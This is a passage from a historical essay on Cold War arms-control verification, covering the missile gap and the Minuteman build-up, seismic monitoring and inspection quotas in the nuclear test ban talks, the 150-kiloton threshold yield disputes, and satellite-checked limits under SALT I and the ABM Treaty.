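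Soviet leaders took the second view. Premier Bulganin continued to press for his own plan, which would have put observers on the ground at large ports and railway junctions. In November Foreign Minister Molotov said that Moscow might consider aerial photography, but only in the final stage of a programme to cut armaments and prohibit atomic weapons. Washington wanted information before limits and Moscow wanted limits before information. Each order suited the side that proposed it. Americans already published much of what Soviet cameras would have shown, whereas secrecy was one of the few military advantages that the weaker Soviet Union had. Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, regarded the whole plan as espionage. (A treaty of 1992 finally allowed such flights.)

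Eisenhower then had the photographs taken without permission. From 1956 the CIA flew the U-2 over the Soviet Union, too high for Soviet fighters to reach. Invention & Technology's *Eyes In The Skies* reports that the U-2's pictures showed the Soviets building bombers far more slowly than Americans had feared. One flight discovered a missile test range at Tyuratam that the CIA had not known about. The flights over Soviet territory ended after the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960. That August a CORONA satellite returned its first film. The camera took pictures from about 100 miles up and wound the exposed film into a capsule, which fell by parachute for an aircraft to catch.

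### The missile gap

By then American politicians were talking about a "missile gap". In 1957 the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet soil, and Khrushchev boasted of having many. A national intelligence estimate adopted in February 1960 projected that the Soviet Union would have 35 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961. According to a recollection released by the Defense Department, a working group of intelligence officers looked for the launchers and reported in April that it could find only one operational site, the Tyuratam test range. The agencies continued to disagree. The first three forecasts below come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the last two from the September 1961 estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment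 of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Who made the estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| All agencies except the Air Force, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

Because the evidence against the missile gap was secret, it did little to inform public debate. Democrats accused Eisenhower's administration of letting the Soviets get ahead. The National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* recounts that officials could not answer with U-2 photographs without revealing what American spying could do. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue and won the 1960 presidential election.

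The September estimate settled the matter for most officials. Analysts judged that they now had good coverage of more than half the areas where the Soviets were most likely to deploy ICBMs. They listed five confirmed or possible launch complexes, including two they had not suspected before, and removed many suspected sites from their list. Besides satellite coverage, the estimate drew on material from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, according to the military writer John D. Gresham. At the low end of the estimate's range, the Soviet Union might have been able to fire only a token salvo.

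The earlier forecasts had gone wrong because analysts misjudged a Soviet decision. In a paper from the summer of 1961, which the State Department later published, officials explained that they had assumed the Soviet Union would steadily deploy its first type of ICBM. They now believed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better one. Photographs taken in 1959 could not have shown whether the Soviet Union would build launchers in empty forest over the next two years.

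The photographs showed that the United States was well ahead and that the threat it had feared was imaginary. By the middle of 1961 it had 42 ICBMs, 80 Polaris missiles on submarines and 1,720 bombers, 555 of them B-52s. The Soviet Union had about 150 heavy bombers and 1,000 medium ones, some of which would have had to serve as tankers. Its main strength was in shorter-range missiles, and the photographs confirmed that these threatened America's allies. Analysts counted 250 to 300 launchers for them, most within reach of Western Europe, and were now surer of that figure than before.

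### A thousand Minutemen

Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, sent the White House his plan for the strategic forces within days of the new estimate. The main question was how many Minutemen to buy. These were small ICBMs, most of which would sit in hardened underground silos spaced so that one explosion could not destroy two. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, Eisenhower's administration had set a goal of 540 by mid-1964. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara recommended 1,000 by mid-1967, including 100 on railway cars.

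Information did keep McNamara from buying many more Minuteman missiles. The Air Force wanted 2,600, and the armed services' proposals together would have cost almost $10 billion more than his over five years. McNamara replied that the extra missiles would destroy few extra targets. He was also confident that if the Soviets built more than even the Air Force expected, he would find out in time to respond. Instead of buying the missiles in advance, he planned to raise production capacity to more than 60 a month. In this respect satellites let a planner prepare for a likely case while keeping the means to deal with a worse one, as advocates of information would expect.

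Even with the new estimate, McNamara wanted more missiles than Kennedy's own staff thought sufficient. The White House aide Carl Kaysen recalled in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he and the science adviser Jerome Wiesner had thought 500 or 600 enough, partly because officials had just sharply lowered their estimate of the Soviet total. General Maxwell Taylor told Kennedy in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* that most of the president's advisers thought the proposed forces were larger than purely military needs could justify, especially given the latest intelligence. Kennedy nevertheless accepted McNamara's figures.

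Kaysen blamed domestic politics. The president had campaigned on the missile gap, Democrats in Congress had repeated the charge, and the Air Force still rejected the lower estimate. In his account, 1,000 was a figure McNamara could defend against people who wanted far more. Kaysen was speaking twenty-five years after losing the argument, but documents from the time support him. Taylor warned in his memorandum that the public seemed to believe security required ever more missiles. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, the budget director, Gordon (1963), listed the arguments against slowing the programme, including McNamara's agreement with most of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the difficulty of persuading Congress to accept a budget without a further build-up.

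McNamara wrote that the number of ICBMs the Soviets would have in the mid-1960s was "intrinsically uncertain", because it depended on decisions they might not yet have made and which American decisions would influence. The September analysts had declined to forecast beyond mid-1963 for much the same reason, though they thought the Soviets could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from then on. Added to the 75 to 125 they forecast for that date, this would make 475 to 725 launchers by mid-1967, while a halt in construction would leave as few as 75. The analysts had narrowed the current number to within 15 launchers, but the 1967 number, which mattered for planning a force for that year, could still vary by 650. McNamara's target list allowed for 400 to 1,100 hardened Soviet missile sites by 1967, although he had no evidence that the Soviets were hardening any.

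Gordon's figures only partly support this argument. McNamara's test in 1963 was whether American forces could absorb a Soviet attack and still kill 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. If every factor took its expected value, they would pass in 1969 without any Minuteman missiles, killing 50 percent of the population and destroying 57 percent of industry. If everything went badly, they would need about 950 Minutemen. A very cautious planner could therefore justify a number close to 1,000. But McNamara had recommended 1,000 two years earlier for a more ambitious aim, which included striking Soviet missiles and bombers, so the two figures may agree partly by coincidence.

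Some officials simply wanted to be ahead. Better knowledge of a rival's weakness would reduce a fear of falling behind, but it does not reduce a wish for superiority. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes the Joint Chiefs in 1962 asking for enough missiles to keep a "clear margin of superiority". McNamara rejected the idea of a force able to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, which he thought infeasible and likely to provoke an arms race. But he promised "substantial military superiority" even after a Soviet attack, and argued that a force able only to destroy cities would do less to protect America's allies.

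These explanations are largely compatible. Uncertainty made a large force defensible, the wish for superiority made it attractive, and domestic bargaining probably decided where between 500 and 2,600 the number would fall. The number kept changing after 1961. Eugene Zuckert (1962), the Air Force secretary, gave Kennedy a goal of 800 as the first Minutemen went on alert, and by the end of 1963 the plan was 1,200. McNamara settled on 1,000 in the mid-1960s.

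### Exposure and the Cuban missiles

Soviet leaders had reason to fear being photographed. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, when Khrushchev was threatening Western access to the city, Kaysen and a Pentagon official, Harry Rowen, sketched an alternative to the American war plan of firing nearly everything at once. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) summarizes the alternative as a small surprise attack on Soviet intercontinental forces. Kaysen told WGBH that such a plan was worth considering partly because Washington had found so few operational ICBM sites, and their liquid-fuelled missiles took a long time to prepare. He was not very confident that the attack would succeed and said he never thought it a good idea to carry it out. But the discovery that calmed fears of a Soviet first strike also made an American one easier to imagine. This is a clear example of the transparency–security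 trade-off, in this case imposed on the Soviet Union without its agreement.

The administration then made its knowledge public on 21 October 1961, when the deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union. He later told WGBH that officials wanted to reassure allies and, after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba that April, to show Khrushchev that they did not feel weak. The news also risked seeming threatening and setting off a Soviet effort to catch up, according to an account on the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

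Some historians think Gilpatric's speech helped lead to the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev had claimed missiles he didn't have to get political results, and Gilpatric publicly exposed the bluff. Building real ICBMs would take years, but Khrushchev had plenty of medium-range missiles that could hit American cities from Cuba, and in 1962 he tried to put them there.

The argument is plausible but hard to prove. Khrushchev had always known how few ICBMs he had, and he could read about the American build-up in the newspapers, so he might have wanted a quick remedy even if Gilpatric had said nothing. Air Force Magazine (2012) considers his low opinion of Kennedy after the Bay of Pigs fundamental to the decision, though this better explains why he expected to get away with putting missiles in Cuba than why he wanted them there. He also had an ally to protect. The Wilson Quarterly describes how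 the invasion pushed Cuba further towards Moscow, which sent tanks, artillery and advisers, and Castro had good reason to expect another attempt. Exposure probably made Khrushchev's position more uncomfortable, but the fact that it came before his decision does not show that it was the deciding factor.

Leaving the error uncorrected would also have done harm. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, belief in the missile gap had worsened relations and contributed to the American decision to put missiles in Europe. If information did harm in this case, most of the harm came from how Washington announced it.

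### The Soviet build-up

After the Cuban crisis the Soviet Union did build the ICBMs that Americans had once imagined, and satellites observed the buildup. American analysts reported in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22* (1963) that they had no evidence the Soviets were trying to outstrip or even match the United States in the number of intercontinental weapons. By about the end of the decade the Soviets had passed the American total of 1,054 ICBMs, and in October 1972 analysts put the Soviet figure at 1,527.

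Forecasters in 1960 predicted too many Soviet missiles, and later forecasters predicted too few. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* attributes the later mistake to a failure to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to equal or exceed American deployments. Near-term projections were better than those for several years ahead, as one would expect, since photographs can show a launcher under construction but not one that a government has yet to order. In 1961 analysts estimated that the Soviets might soon be able to complete a site in about 18 months, while McNamara expected a new Minuteman to take about 26. Even if a satellite spotted a site on the first day of construction, an American missile ordered in response would be ready about eight months after the Soviet one. The United States could tolerate that delay while it had a large lead, but the Soviets wanted to eliminate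 that lead.

In his memorandum, Taylor had raised the possibility that the American build-up would cause a Soviet one, and called the question difficult to analyse. It remains difficult because Soviet leaders might have wanted parity whatever McNamara did. But ignorance of American forces poorly explains their choice. American officials announced the size of the Minuteman force in public, and the Soviets kept building after that force stopped growing. Their behaviour looks more like the prisoner's dilemma than the stag hunt, at least while they were behind. They also had no assurance that a later president would keep the force at 1,000 missiles.

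American behavior gives more support to the idea that information encourages restraint. The United States did not order more Minutemen as the Soviet total approached and then passed its own, whereas in 1960 a forecast alone had been enough to start a panic. Satellites must have helped, since officials could follow the build-up site by site, and so must the diminishing returns that McNamara had calculated. But the restraint applied only to launchers, and from 1970 the United States added weapons by putting several warheads on each of many of its missiles.

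### Gaddis on reconnaissance

The historian John Lewis Gaddis partly credited reconnaissance for the absence of war between the superpowers. In *The Long Peace* (1987) he described a "reconnaissance satellite regime", in which each tacitly let the other watch it from above. An essay in E-International Relations quotes his claim that satellites let the rivals judge each other's capabilities "to a degree that is totally unprecedented" among great powers. Knowing a rival's capabilities guards against the mistaken optimism that Fearon described, and a government that knows its rival is watching has less hope of surprising it.

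Later research suggests the same. In *Spying from Space*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, two political scientists examine how reconnaissance satellites affect disputes between states. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, they say that satellites make surprise attacks harder and appear to have contributed to peace. But countries that can launch spy satellites also tend to be rich and well armed, so it is difficult to tell how much of the effect comes from the satellites themselves.

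The record up to 1969 supports Gaddis best on miscalculation about existing forces. Without the photographs, American leaders would have gone through the Berlin crisis believing they might be behind. In October 1962 a U-2 found the missiles in Cuba before Khrushchev was ready to reveal them, which gave Kennedy several days to choose a response in private. The record supports Gaddis less well on peace in general. The Cuban crisis, the worst of the Cold War, came two years after CORONA began to work, and the weapons themselves gave both governments a powerful reason to avoid war. Reconnaissance also did little to restrain what either side built.

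Gaddis's case also depends on restraint. The Soviet Union had shot down a U-2 and at first objected to spy satellites, but neither side made a practice of attacking the other's satellites. Each could have tried to blind the other but chose not to, even without a treaty, partly because it wanted to keep its own satellites. In 1972 the two governments made this restraint formal by promising not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification.

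## How much verification the nuclear test bans needed

Satellites could count missile launchers but could not show whether a tremor deep inside the Soviet Union was a nuclear test or an earthquake. This was a problem from 1958 to 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Public alarm about radioactive fallout had pushed them into talks, especially after an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and one of the crew died. The three governments never agreed on how much verification a complete ban needed, and in 1963 they settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

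### Telling a test from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the first seismic wave to arrive should lift the ground at every recording station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, and the ground first rises at some stations and drops at others. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, explain that this was the only method of telling the two apart that Western and Soviet experts accepted when they met in Geneva in 1958. The method worked badly for small events because the ground is always shaking slightly, and a weak signal often emerges from this noise so gradually that nobody can tell whether the first movement was up or down. Western experts also distrusted readings from Soviet-run stations, where a technician could reverse the recorded direction by switching a few wires.

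The experts had records of only one contained underground nuclear test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons in Nevada. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 13 kilotons.) They recommended some 170 monitoring posts around the world and expected these to identify 90 percent of seismic events as large as a five-kiloton explosion. Estimates of how many unidentified events would be left for inspection ranged from 20 to 100 a year. Within months, American officials cited new tests to argue that the network would achieve 90 percent only for events of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales estimate that the actual number was about zero.

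In the early 1960s seismologists found a better way to tell explosions from earthquakes. Some seismic waves travel through the earth's interior and others along its surface. When an earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong interior waves, the earthquake produces much stronger surface waves. The discovery came too late to affect the talks. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the US government had wanted in 1963.

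Inspectors would have investigated the events that seismometers could not identify. An American outline in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* describes a team flying low over the site, searching on foot and, if necessary, drilling for radioactive debris, which an earthquake does not produce. Because distant stations could locate an event only roughly, the team would have to search 700 to 800 square kilometres. Soviet observers would watch the inspectors, and the team could travel under safeguards. Moscow still feared espionage. According to a chronology in TIME, it complained in 1961 that the West wanted inspections only to send in "NATO spies".

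### Three inspections or seven

American negotiators at first wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and by early 1963 they had lowered the number to seven. The Soviet Union offered three in 1960, withdrew the offer in 1961 and later offered two or three again.

American research suggested that 10 to 15 Soviet seismic events a year of magnitude 4.75 or more would remain unidentified. For a rough calculation, suppose there are 15, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. They would have a 20 percent chance of visiting the test site with three inspections and a 47 percent chance with seven. If three of the 15 were tests, the chance of visiting at least one would be 52 percent with three inspections and 88 percent with seven. In practice, other intelligence would help inspectors choose, though they might search the right area and find nothing.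 The odds would be worse for smaller tests because small earthquakes are more common.

Seven inspections would deter cheating better than three, but the calculation does not show how many would be enough. That depended on how patient the Soviets were, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and nobody in Washington knew how much Khrushchev would risk for a secret test.

On 16 January 1963 the Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko asked William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, exactly how extra seismic stations would affect the number of inspections. Foster doubted that there was an exact relationship and said that political judgments came into play. Three years earlier, according to the background paper *Brief Summary--Current Status Geneva Test Ban Negotiations*, American officials had refused to accept a quota based on "a purely political decision". Foster also argued that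 three inspections a year would be too few in practice, because the United States would have to save one until the end of each year, leaving only two for the other months. Fedorenko answered that the United States could not have halved its original demand if that demand had had any foundation.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, looked for a way around the deadlock. In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, he pointed out that about three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kuril Islands and Kamchatka, remote Pacific regions with few military secrets. The United States could accept three inspections anywhere in the Soviet Union if it got two more for the Kurils alone. Wiesner thought this would deter cheating about as well as five inspections anywhere. It would also have eased the trade-off between transparency and security,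 since the two extra inspections would have revealed little. But he was not sure that Moscow wanted a ban at all, and the two sides never agreed on a number of inspections.

Richards and Zavales doubt that enough senators would have voted for the complete ban, even if the two sides had agreed on a number of inspections. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days. The treaty did not mention inspection. Governments could detect the forbidden tests from outside the testing country by their sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. Leaving out underground tests also suited people who wanted to keep testing. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the United States carried on an extensive underground programme.

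The treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the open air and greatly reduced fallout. France and China refused to sign, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980. Thomas Cochran, a campaigner for a complete ban, wrote in a 1988 paper kept by the Federation of American Scientists that the only disputes about compliance concerned radioactive material leaking from underground tests. The treaty did not slow testing. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, also found no decline in the number of tests.

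### What counts as adequate

The Cambridge scholars considered verification adequate if it caught militarily important violations in time, but some Americans wanted more certainty. In an oral history for ADST (2016), which interviews former diplomats, one participant in the talks recalled that Washington insisted that a ban needed inspections "to be foolproof".

People who accepted the lower standard could still disagree about which violations were important, partly because they disagreed about how much a country could learn from small tests. In 1958 a panel of American scientists under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that a monitoring system could detect explosions down to one or two kilotons and that the remaining risk was small. The panel thought continued testing would be worse for the United States because it would erode the American lead. In 1962 another panel, under the Pentagon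 official Paul Nitze, estimated that a proposed system would have a similar threshold of 1.5 to 3 kilotons in one common type of rock, but 10 to 20 in loose soil. Nitze said the Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of weapons design below that threshold.

Early detection is also of little use to a government that cannot respond. The three powers had stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, without any agreed verification. In September 1961 the Soviet Union began a huge series of tests that it had evidently been preparing for some time. The United States detected them easily but was poorly prepared to resume its own, because its weapons laboratories had not been allowed even to buy cable in case this looked like preparation. The Joint Chiefs learned from this and asked in 1963 that the country stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly. Unlike inspections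 of earthquake sites, such readiness reduces what a country can gain by breaking out of a test ban.

Nancy Gallagher, who directed a government task force on a comprehensive test ban in 2000 and 2001, drew a general argument from the test ban talks. She argues that evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers, but that how much of the remaining doubt to accept is a political decision. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) summarizes her view and applies it to limits on AI training. According to the bookseller Mighty Ape's description of her book, she also finds that the assumptions behind American verification policy shaped domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreements.

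The quota dispute mostly supports her. Better seismology helped bring the American demand down from 20 to seven, but it could not settle whether the number should be seven or three. Romney's testimony suggests, however, that experts can get the range itself wrong. A politician who relied on him in 1959 would have thought a ban far harder to monitor than it was.

### Muffled explosions

In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A government panel that year accepted the principle but thought the method would probably reduce an explosion's apparent size only about tenfold. Hans Bethe presented the theory in Geneva, although he favoured a ban. He recalled that the Soviet delegates seemed stunned, because the theory implied that Americans thought them capable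 of cheating on a massive scale. They eventually accepted the theory but said nobody had proved it would work in practice.

Supporters and opponents of a ban could then both point to real uncertainty about hiding tests in cavities. Opponents stressed how much a cavity might hide, and Romney told Congress in 1963 that one could weaken a signal by a factor of 200. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to build one in secret. The cavity for an American project to muffle an explosion of only a tenth of a kiloton was expected to cost $3.2 million and take a year. By 1965 the project had spent more than that budget without starting to dig, even though it did not have to hide the work.

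Further research reduced the disagreement without ending it. In *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, Sykes and Evernden (1982) argued that seismic networks could monitor a complete ban even if a country took extreme measures to evade them. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, a paper from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that even extensive networks inside a country could not identify every explosion, and left the acceptable risk to political and military judgment. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment reported that muffling was not credible above ten kilotons. Experts still disagreed about the smallest explosion that a good network could reliably monitor, with estimates ranging from one kiloton to ten. People who accepted the same evidence could therefore disagree about whether a ban was verifiable, depending on how much military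 importance they gave a five-kiloton test.

The argument continues, and The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* describes a recent American charge that China had tested in secret. The international body that monitors for nuclear tests said it had detected no matching event at the alleged time and place.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the American disarmament agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismologists could have monitored any of these limits from abroad, so the final number probably reflected weapons plans. The treaty took effect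 only in 1976, which gave both countries time to test larger warheads first.

Explosions near the 150-kiloton limit were easy to detect, but their yield was harder to measure. Officials believed their estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test would nearly always be estimated at between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Nixon and Ford administrations considered this adequate because they thought the Soviet Union could gain little from an occasional test above the limit and could not exceed it regularly without being noticed.

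From 1976, however, Air Force analysts reported several Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. They had worked out the relation between seismic magnitude and yield, the energy an explosion releases, largely from tests in Nevada. The rock deep beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy. Beneath the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the rock is old and cold and transmits the waves strongly, so the same bomb produces a larger signal. Richards and Zavales give formulas that seismologists later found for the two sites, where *m* is magnitude and *Y* is yield in kilotons:

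Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

Semipalatinsk: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

Suppose the Soviet Union tests a 100-kiloton bomb, which the treaty allows. The logarithm of 100 is 2, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 1.5 = 5.95. An analyst who uses the Nevada formula solves 5.95 = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* and gets 321 kilotons, more than twice the limit. The same bomb would have registered only 5.54 in Nevada, so the analyst should have subtracted 0.41 from the magnitude before using the formula.

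| Amount subtracted | Corrected magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.95 | 321 kilotons |
| 0.205 (half the bias) | 5.745 | 179 kilotons |
| 0.41 (the whole bias) | 5.54 | 100 kilotons |

American seismologists had known about the problem since at least 1965, when an 80-kiloton test in Alaska read as 300 on the Nevada formula. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed to a correction but chose one about half as large as the data suggested, because they did not want to underestimate Soviet tests. The middle row of the table shows how this could turn a legal test into an apparent violation. (The government kept its own formula secret, so its actual errors would have differed.)

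During the 1980s American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Office of Technology Assessment disagreed. Depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, but so did about as many American tests. Some estimates above the limit were to be expected, because random error remains even after a perfect correction, and about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would be estimated as larger. Van der Vink directed the Office's study, so his later article is not independent support for it. But researchers at Livermore, which designed nuclear weapons, had also found the Soviet record consistent with the limit.

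Some officials also misrepresented the uncertainty. They told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300, as if the Soviet Union could safely test anywhere in that range. A 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less. If the errors were independent, the chance of two such tests both being measured that low was about one in 1,600.

Better information would have helped, and the treaty required the two countries to exchange data on their test sites, including the yields of past explosions, once both had ratified it. But the Senate held back its consent, partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately. The limit still held for 14 years without ratification, during which the two countries carried out about 500 tests. It did less for predictability than it could have, because Washington did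 not believe that Moscow was complying.

### Measuring each other's tests

President Reagan wanted to replace distant seismometers with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the speed at which the shock wave crushes the cable indicates the yield. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each tried out measurement methods on a test at the other's site.

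According to van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX put the yield of the American test in Nevada at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. American officials insisted that the test had complied, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, as planned. The CORRTEX reading did not prove a violation, since the method had a claimed uncertainty of about 30 percent, but American officials had to explain why a measurement above the limit did not necessarily mean cheating.

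In 1990 the first Bush administration stopped describing Soviet violations as "likely", and the Senate unanimously approved the treaty with new verification procedures. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete ban had used the dispute to delay one. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that promoted test ban monitoring, but a former Pentagon official gave a similar account in 1988, writing that some officials liked CORRTEX because it could not help verify a complete ban. CORRTEX needs a cable beside a declared test, and a complete ban would allow no tests. But the wish to keep testing does not explain every senator's doubts, and the new procedures helped the treaty through the Senate.

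Scientists had meanwhile begun to build monitoring methods that governments could share. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body attached to the disarmament conference in Geneva, spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor a possible comprehensive ban. As Daley notes, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 later adopted concepts from this work. The treaty's main seismic network of 50 stations was designed to detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America, and parts of it were running in 1995, before the treaty text was complete. But seismologists had been able to meet the 1963 verification standard since the late 1960s, and full negotiations on a comprehensive treaty did not begin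 until 1994. The experts' work did not make governments want a treaty, but it probably made the verification terms easier to settle once they did.

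## SALT I and the ABM Treaty, limits checked by satellite

Missile launchers were much easier to monitor than small underground explosions. By the end of the 1960s, satellites photographed them well enough that the United States was willing to sign limits on them without sending inspectors. In May 1972 it signed two such agreements with the Soviet Union, often called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for those missiles.

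### How defences could feed an offensive race

By 1966 the Soviet Union had begun to install interceptor missiles around Moscow. In September 1967 the United States announced a "thin" missile defence, which it said was mainly against China. Critics of both projects thought such defences would lead the two countries to build more offensive weapons.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose a country believes it can deter an attack as long as 200 of its warheads would reach their targets. Its rival then installs 100 interceptors. Because they have never been used in a war, a cautious planner assumes that each will stop one warhead, and she asks for 300 warheads. If she also thinks the rival could add 400 interceptors before her own country could respond, she asks for 700. If the rival does build all 500 interceptors but they work only half the time, they stop 250 warheads and 450 get through,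 more than twice the 200 that would have got through if the rival had built no defence.

Defences might also make it more tempting to strike first. If a country fires all 1,000 of its warheads at a rival with 200 perfect interceptors, 800 get through. But if the rival attacks first and destroys all but 250 of those warheads, the same interceptors cut the retaliation to 50.

The argument assumes that a country can add warheads more easily than its rival can add interceptors. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which the United States began to deploy in 1970, made this likely because they allow one missile to release several warheads at separate targets. The two governments wrote in the treaty's preamble that limits on defences would be "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*,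 from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reproduces the preamble with an American commentary.

### The bargain of 1972

The Soviet Union at first tried to limit the talks to defences, but the United States refused. According to FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States had added no strategic missiles since 1967, while the Soviet Union was deploying some 200 ICBMs a year. On 9 January 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, privately suggested a trade to the Soviet ambassador. According to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Nixon and Arms Control*, the United States would accept an agreement on defences if the Soviet Union kept working on offensive limits, and neither would start building new ICBM launchers in the meantime. Senior American security officials did not know about these private talks. In May 1971 the two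 governments announced that they would pursue a permanent treaty on defences and some limits on offensive weapons.

The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, at least 1,300 kilometres apart. Each area could have no more than 100 interceptors and 100 launchers. A 1974 protocol reduced the two areas to one. The treaty also banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land, as well as launchers that could reload quickly. It set detailed limits on radars because a large radar takes years to build and is hard to hide, whereas a factory might produce interceptors quickly. A country preparing to break out of the treaty would therefore probably have to build the radars first.

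The Interim Agreement was to last five years. Neither country could start building new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, though each could finish those already under construction. The figures below come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launch tubes on submarines in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
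| Most launch tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

A country could exceed its 1972 number of submarine tubes only by retiring an older launcher for each new one. The Soviet Union had the higher limits, but the agreement left out bombers, in which the United States was well ahead, and did not limit warheads. An encyclopedia entry, *SALT Treaties*, describes the agreement's limits on strategic missiles as only modest.

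### Checking without inspectors

Both agreements relied on national technical means of verification, chiefly satellites. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to deliberately hide anything in a way that would impede them. The ban on concealment exempted current construction and assembly practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. The text of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) includes an American statement stressing that the ban covered submarines in port or being fitted out.

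The ban on concealment made satellite photographs more useful. From 1972, a new cover over a missile silo, which might once have been ordinary military secrecy, was grounds for a complaint even if analysts had no idea what was underneath. The agreements thus protected the information each government needed to check them, without requiring either to admit inspectors.

Complaints went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a permanent body in which each country had a commissioner and a small delegation. It considered ambiguous activities and accidental interference with satellites, worked out how to dismantle surplus weapons, and could discuss amendments. Governments could also volunteer information there. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017) notes that the commission could not impose sanctions. According to the American commentary reproduced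 by FAS, whenever the United States raised a question there, the Soviet Union either stopped the activity or supplied information that eased American concern. This official American judgment is better evidence than Soviet assurances would be, though the American government had a stake in the agreements' reputation.

### Why a freeze failed in 1964

The United States had proposed something similar eight years earlier. In January 1964, at a disarmament conference in Geneva, it suggested exploring a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of strategic weapons, including defences. The proposal failed, and Coe and Vaynman compare it with SALT I in the appendix to their article.

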